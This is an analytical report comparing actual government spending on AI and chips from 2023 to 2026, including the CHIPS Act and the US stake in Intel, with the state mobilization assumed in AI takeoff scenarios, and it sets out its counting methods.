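# Government AI spending from 2023 to 2026 compared with the state mobilization assumed in AI takeoff scenarios

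## What counts as a government commitment to AI, and how to measure it

Government spending on artificial intelligence (AI) covers the funding, credit, tax relief and equity investment that states provide for AI systems and for the chips, data centres and power supply behind them. Between 2023 and late 2026, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and several Gulf states announced programmes of this kind. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that governments will go much further and at some point spend on AI as the United States once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. This report examines whether they have begun to do so.

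Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability. Takeoff scenarios are models or narratives of that period that specify dates, computing power and spending. Several include state mobilization, meaning that a government directs a large share of national resources to AI through money, control of companies or legal compulsion. For comparison, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year and NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo programme at around 0.8%.

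The size of a government's commitment to AI depends first on whether private money counts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated in June that the biggest American technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. With that money included, the United States is already well past the share of GDP it spent on Apollo. Measuring public money alone means relying on sums that governments quote in several incompatible ways.

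### From chip factory to data centre

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the takeoff scenario AI 2027, measures it in H100 equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Based on bottlenecks in the supply chain, it projects that the world's stock will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100 equivalents. To convert spending into compute, Berg and Ho estimate that a dollar spent on H100s buys about 22 billion operations a second, that this figure improves by about 30% a year, and that about a fifth of a project's budget goes to things other than hardware.

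The supply chain has many steps and few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture chips, including the AI chips that Nvidia designs. Other companies assemble the chips into servers, which data-centre operators house, power and cool. Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of a data centre's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite.

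A government can support any link in the AI supply chain. A tax exemption for a data centre supports AI directly. A subsidy to a chip factory takes years to affect compute, and part of it may never do so, because semiconductors are inputs to many industries (Congressional Research Service, *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*, 2026).

Some valuable help also costs the state almost nothing. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, while losing the usual state tax incentives costs it $338 million. They admit that the model's assumptions are contestable, but it is plausible that the delay costs more. A government may therefore do more for a data centre by speeding up permits and grid connections than by cutting its taxes, and spending totals would not include that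 help.

### The forms a commitment takes

A state-linked commitment is money, credit, tax relief or ownership that a government, or a body it controls, has pledged to AI or to the chips and power AI needs. Article 1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* lists forms that such commitments can take. Under it, a government makes a financial contribution when it transfers funds directly (grants, loans, share purchases), agrees to a possible transfer (loan guarantees), gives up revenue (tax credits), buys goods, or pays into a funding mechanism. The agreement counts a contribution as a subsidy only if it confers a benefit on the recipient. A state-linked commitment doesn't have to meet that condition, because a government can steer an industry by buying shares in it at a fair price.

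Grants are easy to measure because their value is the amount awarded. Tax credits are harder because the state sets the rate but companies decide how much to invest, so nobody knows the cost until the companies file their claims. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics, also noted in its work on a new database of subsidies to 525 large industrial firms that many tax concessions do nothing for a company without profits.

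With a loan, the state expects its money back, and the borrower's gain is the interest it saves. The sum of those savings is the loan's grant equivalent: its value to the recipient, expressed as if it were a grant. One worked method comes from the European Commission's *Calculation of the Gross Grant Equivalent (GGE)* (2025), written for officials who must register small amounts of state aid. Take the interest rate the market would charge (M), subtract the rate the borrower pays (R), multiply by the balance outstanding each year, discount each year's saving back to the day of the loan at a rate d, and add up:

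grant equivalent = Σ (M − R) × balance in year t ÷ (1 + d)^t

In the Commission's example, a company borrows €500,000 for five years at 3.5%, when the market rate would be 6.31%, and repays it all at the end. It saves €14,050 a year in interest. Discounted at 5.11%, five years of savings come to €60,645, or about 12% of the loan (the guidance misprints the total in its last line). The Commission also allows a shortcut of 4% of the loan for each year, which would give 20% here, but only for aid of up to €300,000. Neither percentage applies to every loan. A riskier borrower would face a higher market rate, so the same loan would be worth more to it.

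With a guarantee, the state pays nothing unless the borrower defaults. The borrower's benefit is similarly measured against the market, as the difference between the premium it pays and the premium a private guarantor would charge. Under the Commission's simplified method, this benefit comes to about 13% of the guaranteed sum over five years.

When a state buys shares, it gets an asset in return. If it pays the market price, the grant equivalent is zero however large the purchase, but the state has still decided where the capital goes. A sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund owned by a state) could direct tens of billions into AI without subsidising anyone. Share purchases therefore need two figures, the price paid and the grant equivalent. There is little evidence on the grant equivalent. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* found more than $50 billion of government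 support to 21 chip-industry firms in 2014–18, with especially large support through cheap loans and share purchases on non-market terms. The OECD's new database does not yet include share purchases.

Fund capital is money the state puts into a vehicle that invests it later. Government purchases, such as a defence ministry's contract for AI services, bring the state something in return and may contain no subsidy, but they are still spending, and any comparison with the Manhattan Project has to include them. The last form, endorsement, provides no money. A president who stands beside executives as they announce a private data centre gives them publicity and perhaps easier permits.

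Countries mix these forms of support differently. The OECD found that industrial firms in Japan, South Korea and the United States get support mainly through tax concessions, European firms more through grants, and Chinese firms through grants and cheap loans from state banks. Counting only grants would therefore overstate Europe's support relative to the others.

### From announcement to payment

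American budget law has the clearest vocabulary for what happens after a spending announcement. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, distinguishes these stages. An authorization act sets up or continues a programme. Some authorization acts provide the money themselves, but often they only permit Congress to fund the programme later. An appropriation act gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to commit a certain sum. The agency incurs an obligation when it enters a binding commitment such as a contract, and an outlay occurs when it pays. Some of the money may never be spent, because funds expire if the agency does not obligate them in time, and Congress can cancel them earlier through a rescission.

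When an agency makes or guarantees a loan, its budget authority covers only the loan's expected cost to the government, not the amount lent, according to the *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A small appropriation can therefore support a large volume of loans. The law requires agencies to discount at the government's own borrowing rate when estimating this cost, and CBO notes that estimates based on market prices are generally higher.

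The CHIPS Act of 2022, the main American law on chip subsidies, appropriated $50 billion to a chip fund, including $39 billion for factories. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026), Congress had taxpayers front $280 billion. That figure covers the whole statute, and most of it is science funding that Congress authorized but left to later acts to fund. Congress had authorized the factory programme in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, and the Commerce Department made its first award only in September 2024, according to GAO.

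By January 2025 the department had awarded $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans. A summary on Legis1, a legislative news site, wrongly described these sums as "distributed". In August 2026 GAO auditors counted 49 projects at 24 companies in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), and the trade outlet Manufacturing Dive, reporting on that audit, gave the amount disbursed as $13.1 billion. A writer can therefore find a source for putting the same law at $280 billion, $50 billion, $39 billion, $30.7 billion or $13.1 billion, and the largest figure is 21 times the smallest.

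Totals that mix public and private money cause a different problem. The European Union's Chips Act has a headline figure of €86 billion up to 2030. The European Commission is responsible for €4.5 billion of that, or 5%, and expects the rest from member states and industry, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Microchips EU off the pace in a global race*, which reports the findings of the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). The 5% is only the Commission's share, and national budgets are public money too, so the split between governments and companies would be a more useful figure.

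### Counting rules

The same rules apply to every country:

- Divide a multi-year total by the number of years it covers. The Manhattan and Apollo percentages are peak years, however, and an average flattens a steep climb, so the highest single year belongs beside the average wherever a budget reveals it.
- State the result as a share of the GDP of the country that pays. A billion dollars is a far larger effort for Taiwan than for the United States.
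- Convert loans and guarantees to their grant equivalent. Where a government keeps the terms secret, give the face value and label it as such.
- Take only the public share of a total that mixes public and private money.
- Count each sum once. If a state puts capital into a fund and the fund buys shares in a chipmaker, the capital is a commitment and the purchase is a payment, and adding them together would double the money.
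- Separate new money, which would not have been available under existing budgets, from relabelled money.
- Keep AI-specific spending (computing centres, models, AI procurement) apart from general chip subsidies.

The rule on new money is the hardest to apply because it depends on what a government would have done otherwise, which budget documents don't show. The practical test is whether the budget line existed before the announcement. This test is useful because the OECD (2026), in a study of industrial policy in 20 countries from 2019 to 2023, found that most policies predated 2019, despite a widespread impression that governments were launching new ones. The study also counted grants, tax relief and financial instruments separately, and put financial instruments at 0.92% of GDP. That figure includes support for many industries besides AI.

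The line between AI spending and chip spending will always be somewhat arbitrary. Counting every chip subsidy as AI spending overstates the effort, but leaving them all out ignores the factories that compute depends on. Reporting two totals, a narrow one for AI and a broad one that adds chips, is better than guessing what percentage of a factory serves AI.

### An invented example

Suppose a country with a GDP of 1,000 billion announces a 10 billion AI programme over five years. Private companies are to supply four fifths of the money. Half of the public part is grants. The other half is five-year loans on the terms of the Commission's example, which give borrowers a benefit worth 12% of the loans' face value.

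| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | as announced | 10 billion |
| Public share | 10 billion × 1/5 | 2 billion |
| Grants | 2 billion × 1/2 | 1 billion |
| Loans, as grant equivalent | 1 billion × 12% | 0.12 billion |
| Public value | 1 billion + 0.12 billion | 1.12 billion |
| Annual public value | 1.12 billion ÷ 5 | 0.224 billion |
| Share of GDP | 0.224 billion ÷ 1,000 billion | 0.022% |

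Dividing the headline total by a single year's GDP gives 1%, a larger share than Apollo's at its peak. The annual public figure is about a forty-fifth of that. Most of the difference comes from removing the private money, which divides the total by five, and averaging over the years, which divides it by five again.

The treatment of the loans matters much less. The annual value would be 240 million with the 20% shortcut and 400 million with the loans at face value. Using face value may be acceptable for some purposes.

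The government in the example decided where a billion in capital went, which is relevant to how much it controls the industry. The grant equivalent is the fairer measure for comparing scale, because the United States did not expect to get back the money it spent on the Manhattan Project.

Relabelling would cut the figure further. If 300 million of the grants came from an existing research budget, the new money would be 820 million, or 164 million a year.

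### The summary row

Each country section closes with one row of five figures. For the invented programme, two years in, with contracts signed for the whole public part and 400 million already paid, it would look like this:

| Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 0.4 billion | 0.224 billion | 0.022% |

"Legally committed" means the face value of obligations, or the appropriation if a government publishes no figures for later stages. "Paid out" means money that has reached the recipient. The annual average is the public value per year under the counting rules, and the share of GDP is calculated from that average. Stock purchases at market price are excluded from the average, but a note gives the price paid.

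Some cells will stay empty, above all for China. The Chinese government has no transparency standards for public spending comparable to the American ones, according to *China's SME Industrial Policy*, a study of support for chip-equipment makers by the newsletter ChinaTalk. Estimating spending from company accounts helps only in part, because just two of the 21 listed firms in the OECD's earlier chip study were Chinese. Many Chinese firms that used to itemise their government grants now combine them in a single line of "other income", according to the OECD. The problem extends beyond China. WTO members must notify their subsidies every year, but the share that made no notification at all rose from 23% in 1995 to 70% in 2025. An empty cell under "paid out" therefore means that nobody has published a figure, and the true sum may be large.

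## What takeoff scenarios assume governments will spend

State mobilization has several parts, and a government can do one without the others. For example, it can start a project that companies pay for, or fund one that companies run. Comparing takeoff scenarios therefore means asking who starts the effort in each, how much money goes into it, whether rival companies' compute is pooled, whether the government compels anyone, and when this happens.

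The US military usually gets what it needs from private industry through long-term contracts, subsidies, investment and its powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put government orders first and direct private industry. *Putting the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this from a wartime economy, where the state directly shapes production, the allocation of labour and consumption. Only one of the scenarios below comes close to a wartime economy.

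Four scenarios are detailed enough to compare with government budgets. Berg and Ho, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, calculated what an American national project could achieve by the end of 2027. *The Project*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human). *AI 2027* is a story with dated events, supported by a forecast of computing power. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy uses an economic model to estimate how long takeoff would last.

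### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

Berg and Ho define an AI Manhattan Project as one that the US government starts, that consolidates the private sector's AI resources, and that brings total investment in compute to roughly the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. Similar proposals were already circulating, including one from a congressional commission in November 2024. At 2025 GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share would be about $122 billion a year and Apollo's about $244 billion.

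These sums are not forecasts of public spending. The third feature concerns total investment, public and private, and Berg and Ho don't specify how much the project would rely on private companies. They also apply Apollo's peak-year share to three consecutive years.

Their calculation converts $244 billion a year into the size of a training run, the computation that produces a model, counted in single arithmetic operations:

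| Step | Calculation | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of spending, with 30% more performance per dollar each year | $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | $974 billion at first-year prices |
| Remove non-hardware costs | × 0.8 | $779 billion |
| Convert dollars to speed | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
| Run for 100 days | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ operations |
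| Chips reach 40% of their rated speed | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Use 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which doubles the speed | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |

The result is about 5,700 times Berg and Ho's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. It is proportional to the budget, so using the Manhattan Project's budget instead would halve it to about 2,800 times GPT-4. The choice between the two historical analogies matters less than the assumption that every chip bought in three years is used for a single 100-day run.

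As a cross-check, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales. On that trend, American buyers would spend around $230 billion a year on hardware anyway, enough for 27 million H100 equivalents in total. Berg and Ho estimate that a 100-day run on those chips would take 3 × 10²⁹ operations, but their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹. AI 2027 gives an H100's speed as 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, applying the last three steps of the table to 27 million H100s gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations, so the headline figure is probably the best of the three.

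The cross-check also implies that the project would buy roughly what the market was already going to buy. The government would add to this by pooling the compute. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the compute behind the largest project by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. Private spending has since far exceeded their trend. The $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues give for spending by American technology companies in 2026 is 2.7 times the Apollo figure.

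Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average draw of 5.7 gigawatts. They consider the hardest case, with all the chips in one place. Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho think a determined government could avoid this delay. Developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, the generators might cost only about $8 billion, and the Defense Production Act would let the project get equipment ahead of other buyers or requisition power from nearby plants.

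The 7.4 gigawatt estimate is probably too low. Berg and Ho apply the 40% utilization rate to electricity as well as to output, but chips still draw a good deal of power while waiting for data. Without the 40% factor on electricity, the figure would be 18.5 gigawatts, or about 15 at the 550 watts per H100 equivalent that AI 2027 projects for 2027. Either is far more than the planned gas capacity, so the government's legal powers over electricity would matter more than its budget.

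Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support for a national project, which they neither recommend nor predict, and list what could go wrong. A war over Taiwan might trigger the project but would also cut off the supply of chips. Scaling up this far requires trial runs that can't be rushed, which they suspect is part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. Heavy buying would also push up prices, so if chip factories can't expand in time, part of an extra $244 billion would go to Nvidia and its suppliers as profit.

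### Trillions, and who pays them

Aschenbrenner expects larger sums. In Situational Awareness, companies train models on a cluster costing $100 billion or more by 2027 or 2028, a trillion-dollar cluster follows at record speed, and Congress appropriates "trillions for chips and power". Spent in one year, a trillion dollars would be about 3.3% of the GDP that Berg and Ho use, or four times NASA's peak share. Spread over five years, it would be about 0.7% a year, slightly less than Apollo. He doesn't say how many years he has in mind, so his forecast could mean yearly spending close to Apollo's share of GDP or several times larger.

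He also doesn't say how much of the money is public. He imagines a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, or a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Under that arrangement, the companies could own the clusters and the government could be their main customer. The essay is consistent with Congress paying all of the cost or only a small part of it.

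AI 2027 forecasts that the world will spend $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Companies provide the money. The leading one earns $140 billion in 2027 and spends $100 billion on compute, so it doesn't need a subsidy, and no government is listed separately among the chip owners. The spending forecast now looks too low, because the American companies' $670 billion for 2026 already exceeds its figure for the whole world, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same costs.

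Davidson's Open Philanthropy model caps spending on the largest training run at about 1% of world GDP, or roughly $1 trillion, although its simulations usually produce AI that can do every cognitive task before spending gets that high. It caps spending on chip research separately, also at 1%. *Bio Anchors*, the earlier forecast that Davidson built on, assumed that spending on the largest run would grow by only 3% a year after reaching about $200 billion.

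Davidson's model does not distinguish state money from private money. He names AI companies reinvesting their revenue and outsiders impressed by demonstrations as possible sources of the new investment, but models neither in detail. Yet he based his growth rates partly on past state mobilization, namely wartime munitions production and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

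Epoch AI's later economic model, *GATE* (2025), doesn't separate government and company spending either. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker that economists use to find the best possible allocation for the whole economy, divides compute between training new models and running existing ones. Because the planner represents both the government and companies, the model can't show how much of the investment a finance ministry would have to provide.

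### Pooled chips and compelled companies

The scenarios rely more on concentrating compute than their dollar figures suggest. In Davidson's model, the fastest gain after wake-up comes from devoting a larger fraction of the world's chips to the largest training run. He guessed that this fraction had room to grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold as of 2023, but would have room to grow only 10-fold to 100-fold by 2030. A government could seek the same gain by ordering companies to pool their chips, which would cost it very little.

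In AI 2027, China nationalizes AI research in mid-2026 and gathers chips in one zone beside a nuclear power plant. Its share of the world's AI compute stays at around 12%, but the share devoted to developing human-level AI rises from 2% to 12% as the country combines its chips in a single national effort. The forecast includes no cost estimate for this effort. If China's share of spending matched its share of compute, it would spend about $120 billion in 2027. That is a rough guess, since in the forecast China relies partly on smuggled chips and on domestic ones that lag behind Nvidia's.

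The American companies in the forecast remain rivals, and by the end of 2027 the leader uses about 20% of the world's AI compute. The US government mostly signs contracts with the leading company and tightens its security. In one of the two endings, the president also uses the Defense Production Act to move rivals' compute to the leader, raising its share to about half. This drastic mobilization would barely appear in government appropriations.

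Only Aschenbrenner's scenario comes close to a wartime economy. The leading companies merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site, and whoever runs the project has to put the economy on a wartime footing to make hundreds of millions of chips. He also wants allies to join, with Britain contributing Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO members their industry. He still doesn't expect literal nationalization, and writes that the project would be unprecedentedly private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction.

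### What sets the spending off

Davidson's wake-up happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. A footnote in the same Open Philanthropy report gives the threshold as 3%. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, so 6% would be worth around $3 trillion and 3% around $1.5 trillion. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

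After wake-up, four things change:

- The share of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.
- World spending on compute doubles about every three years.
- Labour and capital for chip research grow by about 17% a year instead of about 4%.
- The number of people working on AI software grows by about 25% a year instead of about 20%.

Some of these rates now look modest. Doubling in three years means growing about 26% a year, while in AI 2027 data-centre spending rises by half between 2025 and 2026. The two figures may not cover the same chips, so comparing them can't show whether the world has woken up in Davidson's sense.

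Research spending also takes effect slowly in his model. Progress in chips depends on cumulative spending, and if annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to grow faster than 10% a year. A government that doubled its chip research budget at wake-up would see little of the benefit during a short takeoff. Davidson estimates that takeoff would last about 12 years if it depended on human investment alone. With AI also automating research, his best guess is five years, and the median across 10,000 simulations is about three.

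He calls his assumptions about spending before and after wake-up "hacky" because he didn't model why companies or governments would choose to invest. In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the same model, wake-up occurs when "people" see AI's economic potential and invest more. Its median date for full automation of cognitive work is slightly later, at 2045, and its median takeoff lasts 3.6 years.

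In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects political alarm to trigger the government project. The cause could be a frightening demonstration, perhaps of AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading American AI companies. In his timeline, the mood in Washington turns somber in 2026 or 2027, and the project gets under way between late 2026 and 2028. AI is rapidly accelerating AI research by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. He is certain the project will happen but not when, since the government might not grasp the situation until that acceleration has begun.

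Berg and Ho don't model a trigger for the project, but fitting in three full years of spending before a giant training run in late 2027 would require starting in late 2024, months before they published. A project that started in July 2025 would complete its third year only in mid-2028, and any further delay would push the run back.

### Does a government takeover have to follow?

Aschenbrenner calls the government project inevitable. An obvious objection is that a government can get what it needs from AI companies without taking them over. This objection is stronger against some premises of his argument than others.

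He starts from the claim that governments react late and then act on a huge scale. His example is the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of officials playing down Covid. This is good evidence that governments can spend heavily and fast, but poor evidence that they would take over companies, because much of the money went to households and businesses as relief, and the drug companies stayed private. By Berg and Ho's count, the government invoked the Defense Production Act more than 100 times during the pandemic, often compelling companies without taking ownership of them.

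He then argues that superintelligence will be a decisive weapon, more like the atomic bomb than the internet, and that democracies keep such weapons under state control. One of his own examples, the B-29 bomber, is evidence against this. It was the most expensive American weapons programme of the Second World War, costing more than the Manhattan Project, and Boeing built it under contract. The atomic bomb had no private buyers, so the state had to pay for everything. AI companies have paying customers and willing investors, so the premise that Congress must provide the trillions is the weakest part of his case.

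Security is a better argument for a state project. Aschenbrenner thinks no private company can protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that this alone is almost enough to require one. He may be right about the companies, but his remedies are strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and physical protection for data centres, and private defence contractors already work under much of this. Security therefore seems to require close supervision rather than a state project.

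Aschenbrenner's point about command is harder to answer. If a system could overpower the US military, few officials would leave it under the sole control of a company's chief executive, whatever the contract said. Regulation might limit what the executive could do with it, but Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion in which the situation changes every week. Whether it would be depends on how long takeoff lasts. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report gives a median of three years, with a 20% chance of less than about ten months. Three years is enough time to pass a law and write contracts. Ten months probably isn't, but it isn't enough to merge the companies and build a trillion-dollar cluster either. Speed therefore favours a takeover over regulation only if the government acts well before the explosion, and Aschenbrenner leaves open whether it will.

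The forecast is also broad enough to be consistent with much of the reply. He says the government will be at the helm "one way or another", so a set of defence contracts could count. His argument makes heavy state involvement seem likely, but a publicly funded merger is only one form it could take. Three of his details are specific enough to check by the end of 2028: the companies merge, Congress appropriates trillions, and the core researchers move to a secure site. His forecast period starts only in late 2026, so low public spending before then is weak evidence against it.

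### The assumptions side by side

The China estimate in the table is the rough one worked out above, and "not specified" means that the scenario leaves the point open.

| | Berg and Ho | Situational Awareness | AI 2027 | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | US government | US government, after a shock | Companies in the US, the state in China | "Relevant actors", not specified further |
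| Money | $122 billion to $244 billion a year (0.4% to 0.8% of US GDP), with the higher figure held for three years | A cluster of $100 billion or more, then one of $1 trillion | World total of $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 | Up to about 1% of world GDP on the largest training run |
| Public share | Not specified | "Trillions" from Congress, share not specified | US companies pay their own way; China perhaps $120 billion in 2027, split not specified | State and private money not distinguished |
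| Compute pooled | Yes | Yes, through a merger | In China, and in one ending in the US | Largest run's share of world compute triples yearly up to a cap |
| Compulsion | Priority orders and requisitioned power | Nominally voluntary | In China, and in one ending in the US | Not modelled |
| Date | Training run by the end of 2027 | Under way between late 2026 and 2028 | China from mid-2026 | When AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks (3% in a footnote) |

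## United States chip subsidies and the government stake in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act became law on 9 August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT's release. It was meant to bring chip factories back to the United States and reduce the country's dependence on Taiwan, but it is also the main American subsidy for the hardware that AI needs. It led to the US government becoming a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel.

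### Capped grants and an uncapped tax credit

The act provides nearly $53 billion for chips, according to GBH (2025), a Boston public broadcaster. Most of this is in the Commerce Department's chip fund, which has $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The research includes advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit, as AI chips require). The rest is in smaller funds for defence, diplomacy and training.

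A company that wants a factory grant first signs a non-binding memorandum with the department and later a final contract. The contract sets a maximum grant and a list of milestones, and the department pays as the company reaches them. The department may also use up to $6 billion of the factory money to cover the expected cost of loans and guarantees, which could support up to $75 billion of lending. By January 2025 it had awarded only $5.5 billion in loans, $5 billion of it to TSMC.

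The fourth form of support is a tax credit, which is separate from the fund. The 2022 law let companies claim back 25% of what they spent on chip factories and the equipment inside them. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% for factories and equipment that come into use after 2025, provided construction starts by the end of 2026. OpenAI has proposed extending the credit to AI data centres.

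The Commerce Department chooses who gets a chip grant and can't award more than Congress voted. The tax credit has no cap, and any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim it. If the credit exceeds the company's tax bill, the Treasury pays the difference in cash. CBO estimated in 2022 that the credit would cost about $24 billion over ten years. Companies' investment plans suggest it will cost more. Intel has announced more than $100 billion of investment in its American sites, and TSMC has committed $165 billion.

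| | Announced US investment | Maximum factory grant | Credit at 25% | Credit at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $100 billion | $7.9 billion | $25 billion | $35 billion |
| TSMC | $165 billion | $6.6 billion | $41 billion | $58 billion |

The credit columns are upper limits because some of the planned spending won't qualify and companies often build less than they announce. But if these two companies carried out their plans in full, the credit would cost up to $66 billion even at the old rate, nearly three times CBO's estimate for the whole industry.

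Actual claims have been slower, at least at Intel. Intel (2026) recorded $678 million from the credit in the first half of 2026, down from $759 million a year earlier despite the higher rate. The 2026 figure implies $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion of qualifying investment in six months, depending on how much of it qualified for the 35% rate. At that pace, Intel would need about two decades to spend its $100 billion. Because Micron, Samsung and others also claim the credit, it will probably cost more than CBO expected, by an amount that depends on what the companies build.

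### Who won the grants, and when they were paid

Four companies won about four fifths of the $30.7 billion in grants awarded by January 2025. TSMC and Samsung also receive support from their home governments.

| Company | Maximum grant | Final contract | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | November 2024 | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | November 2024 | Arizona |
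| Micron | $6.2 billion | December 2024 | Idaho, New York |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | December 2024 | Texas |

The delay came before the final contracts were signed. Intel signed its memorandum in March 2024 and its contract on 25 November, more than two years after the act became law. It received its first payment within about five weeks because it had already done some of the work. TSMC also received its first $1.5 billion before the end of 2024.

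In December 2024, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told investors that the subsidy agreement was "ironclad" and that the company was perhaps a third of the way through its milestones. By late June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. It had requested another $850 million that it had earned but not been paid, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder. The Trump administration had put the remaining money on hold in March to renegotiate the agreement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

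The Commerce Department had paid companies a total of $13.1 billion by the August 2026 audit. Intel received $7.9 billion in factory grants, about 60% of that total if the auditors counted all of it. Intel received most of this money in a single day, on terms very different from those of its 2024 contract.

### The Intel deal

Under the agreement that Intel announced on 22 August 2025, the government would take 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake costing $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was factory grant money that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. According to Paisner, Secure Enclave's funding came from money originally intended for the wider CHIPS programme.

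*How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department paid the $5.7 billion in full at the closing on 27 August, and Intel issued it about 275 million shares. Intel put the other 159 million or so shares in escrow, a holding account, and releases them as the Secure Enclave payments come in. If Intel stops being eligible for those payments, the department gets half of the remaining escrowed shares without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half.

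| Part of the deal | Shares | Price | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued at closing | about 275 million | $5.7 billion | Paid in full |
| In escrow | about 159 million | up to $3.2 billion | About 28 million released |
| Warrant | up to 241 million | $20 a share | Not exercisable |

The figure of 28 million shares combines Kasanmascheff's count of 24 million for the first nine months of 2026 with about 4 million released in 2025, based on Intel's quarterly filings. At roughly $20 a share, Intel has therefore earned less than $0.6 billion of the $3.2 billion.

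The warrant lets the government buy more Intel shares at a fixed price, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business (the factories, which also make chips for other companies) falls below 51% within five years. At Intel's closing share price of $62.54 on 1 December 2026, the warrant would be worth about $10 billion if that happened. This gives Intel's shareholders a strong reason not to sell control of the factories, at no cost to the state.

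The stake gives the government few formal powers. It has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most matters. The exceptions include votes that could jeopardise the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had first spoken of non-voting shares, according to Fortune (2025). The final arrangement helps Intel's directors more than non-voting shares would have, because it adds a reliable block of votes to their side. Paisner alleges in the complaint that this private benefit compromised the directors when they approved the deal.

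The department also dropped the milestones attached to Intel's $5.7 billion and gave up its rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or to share in profits from it.

### What the unsealed papers describe

On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Four days later Tan met him at the White House. Trump said afterwards that he had asked for 10% of the company and that Tan had agreed to consider it.

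Intel's notes and board minutes, which became public in 2026 through Paisner's lawsuit, are the clearest evidence of what followed. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told Zinsner not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) recounts, from WIRED's reporting, a summary for the directors in which Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but warned that refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also asked them to consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers. The minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive to Intel. The board approved the deal two days later.

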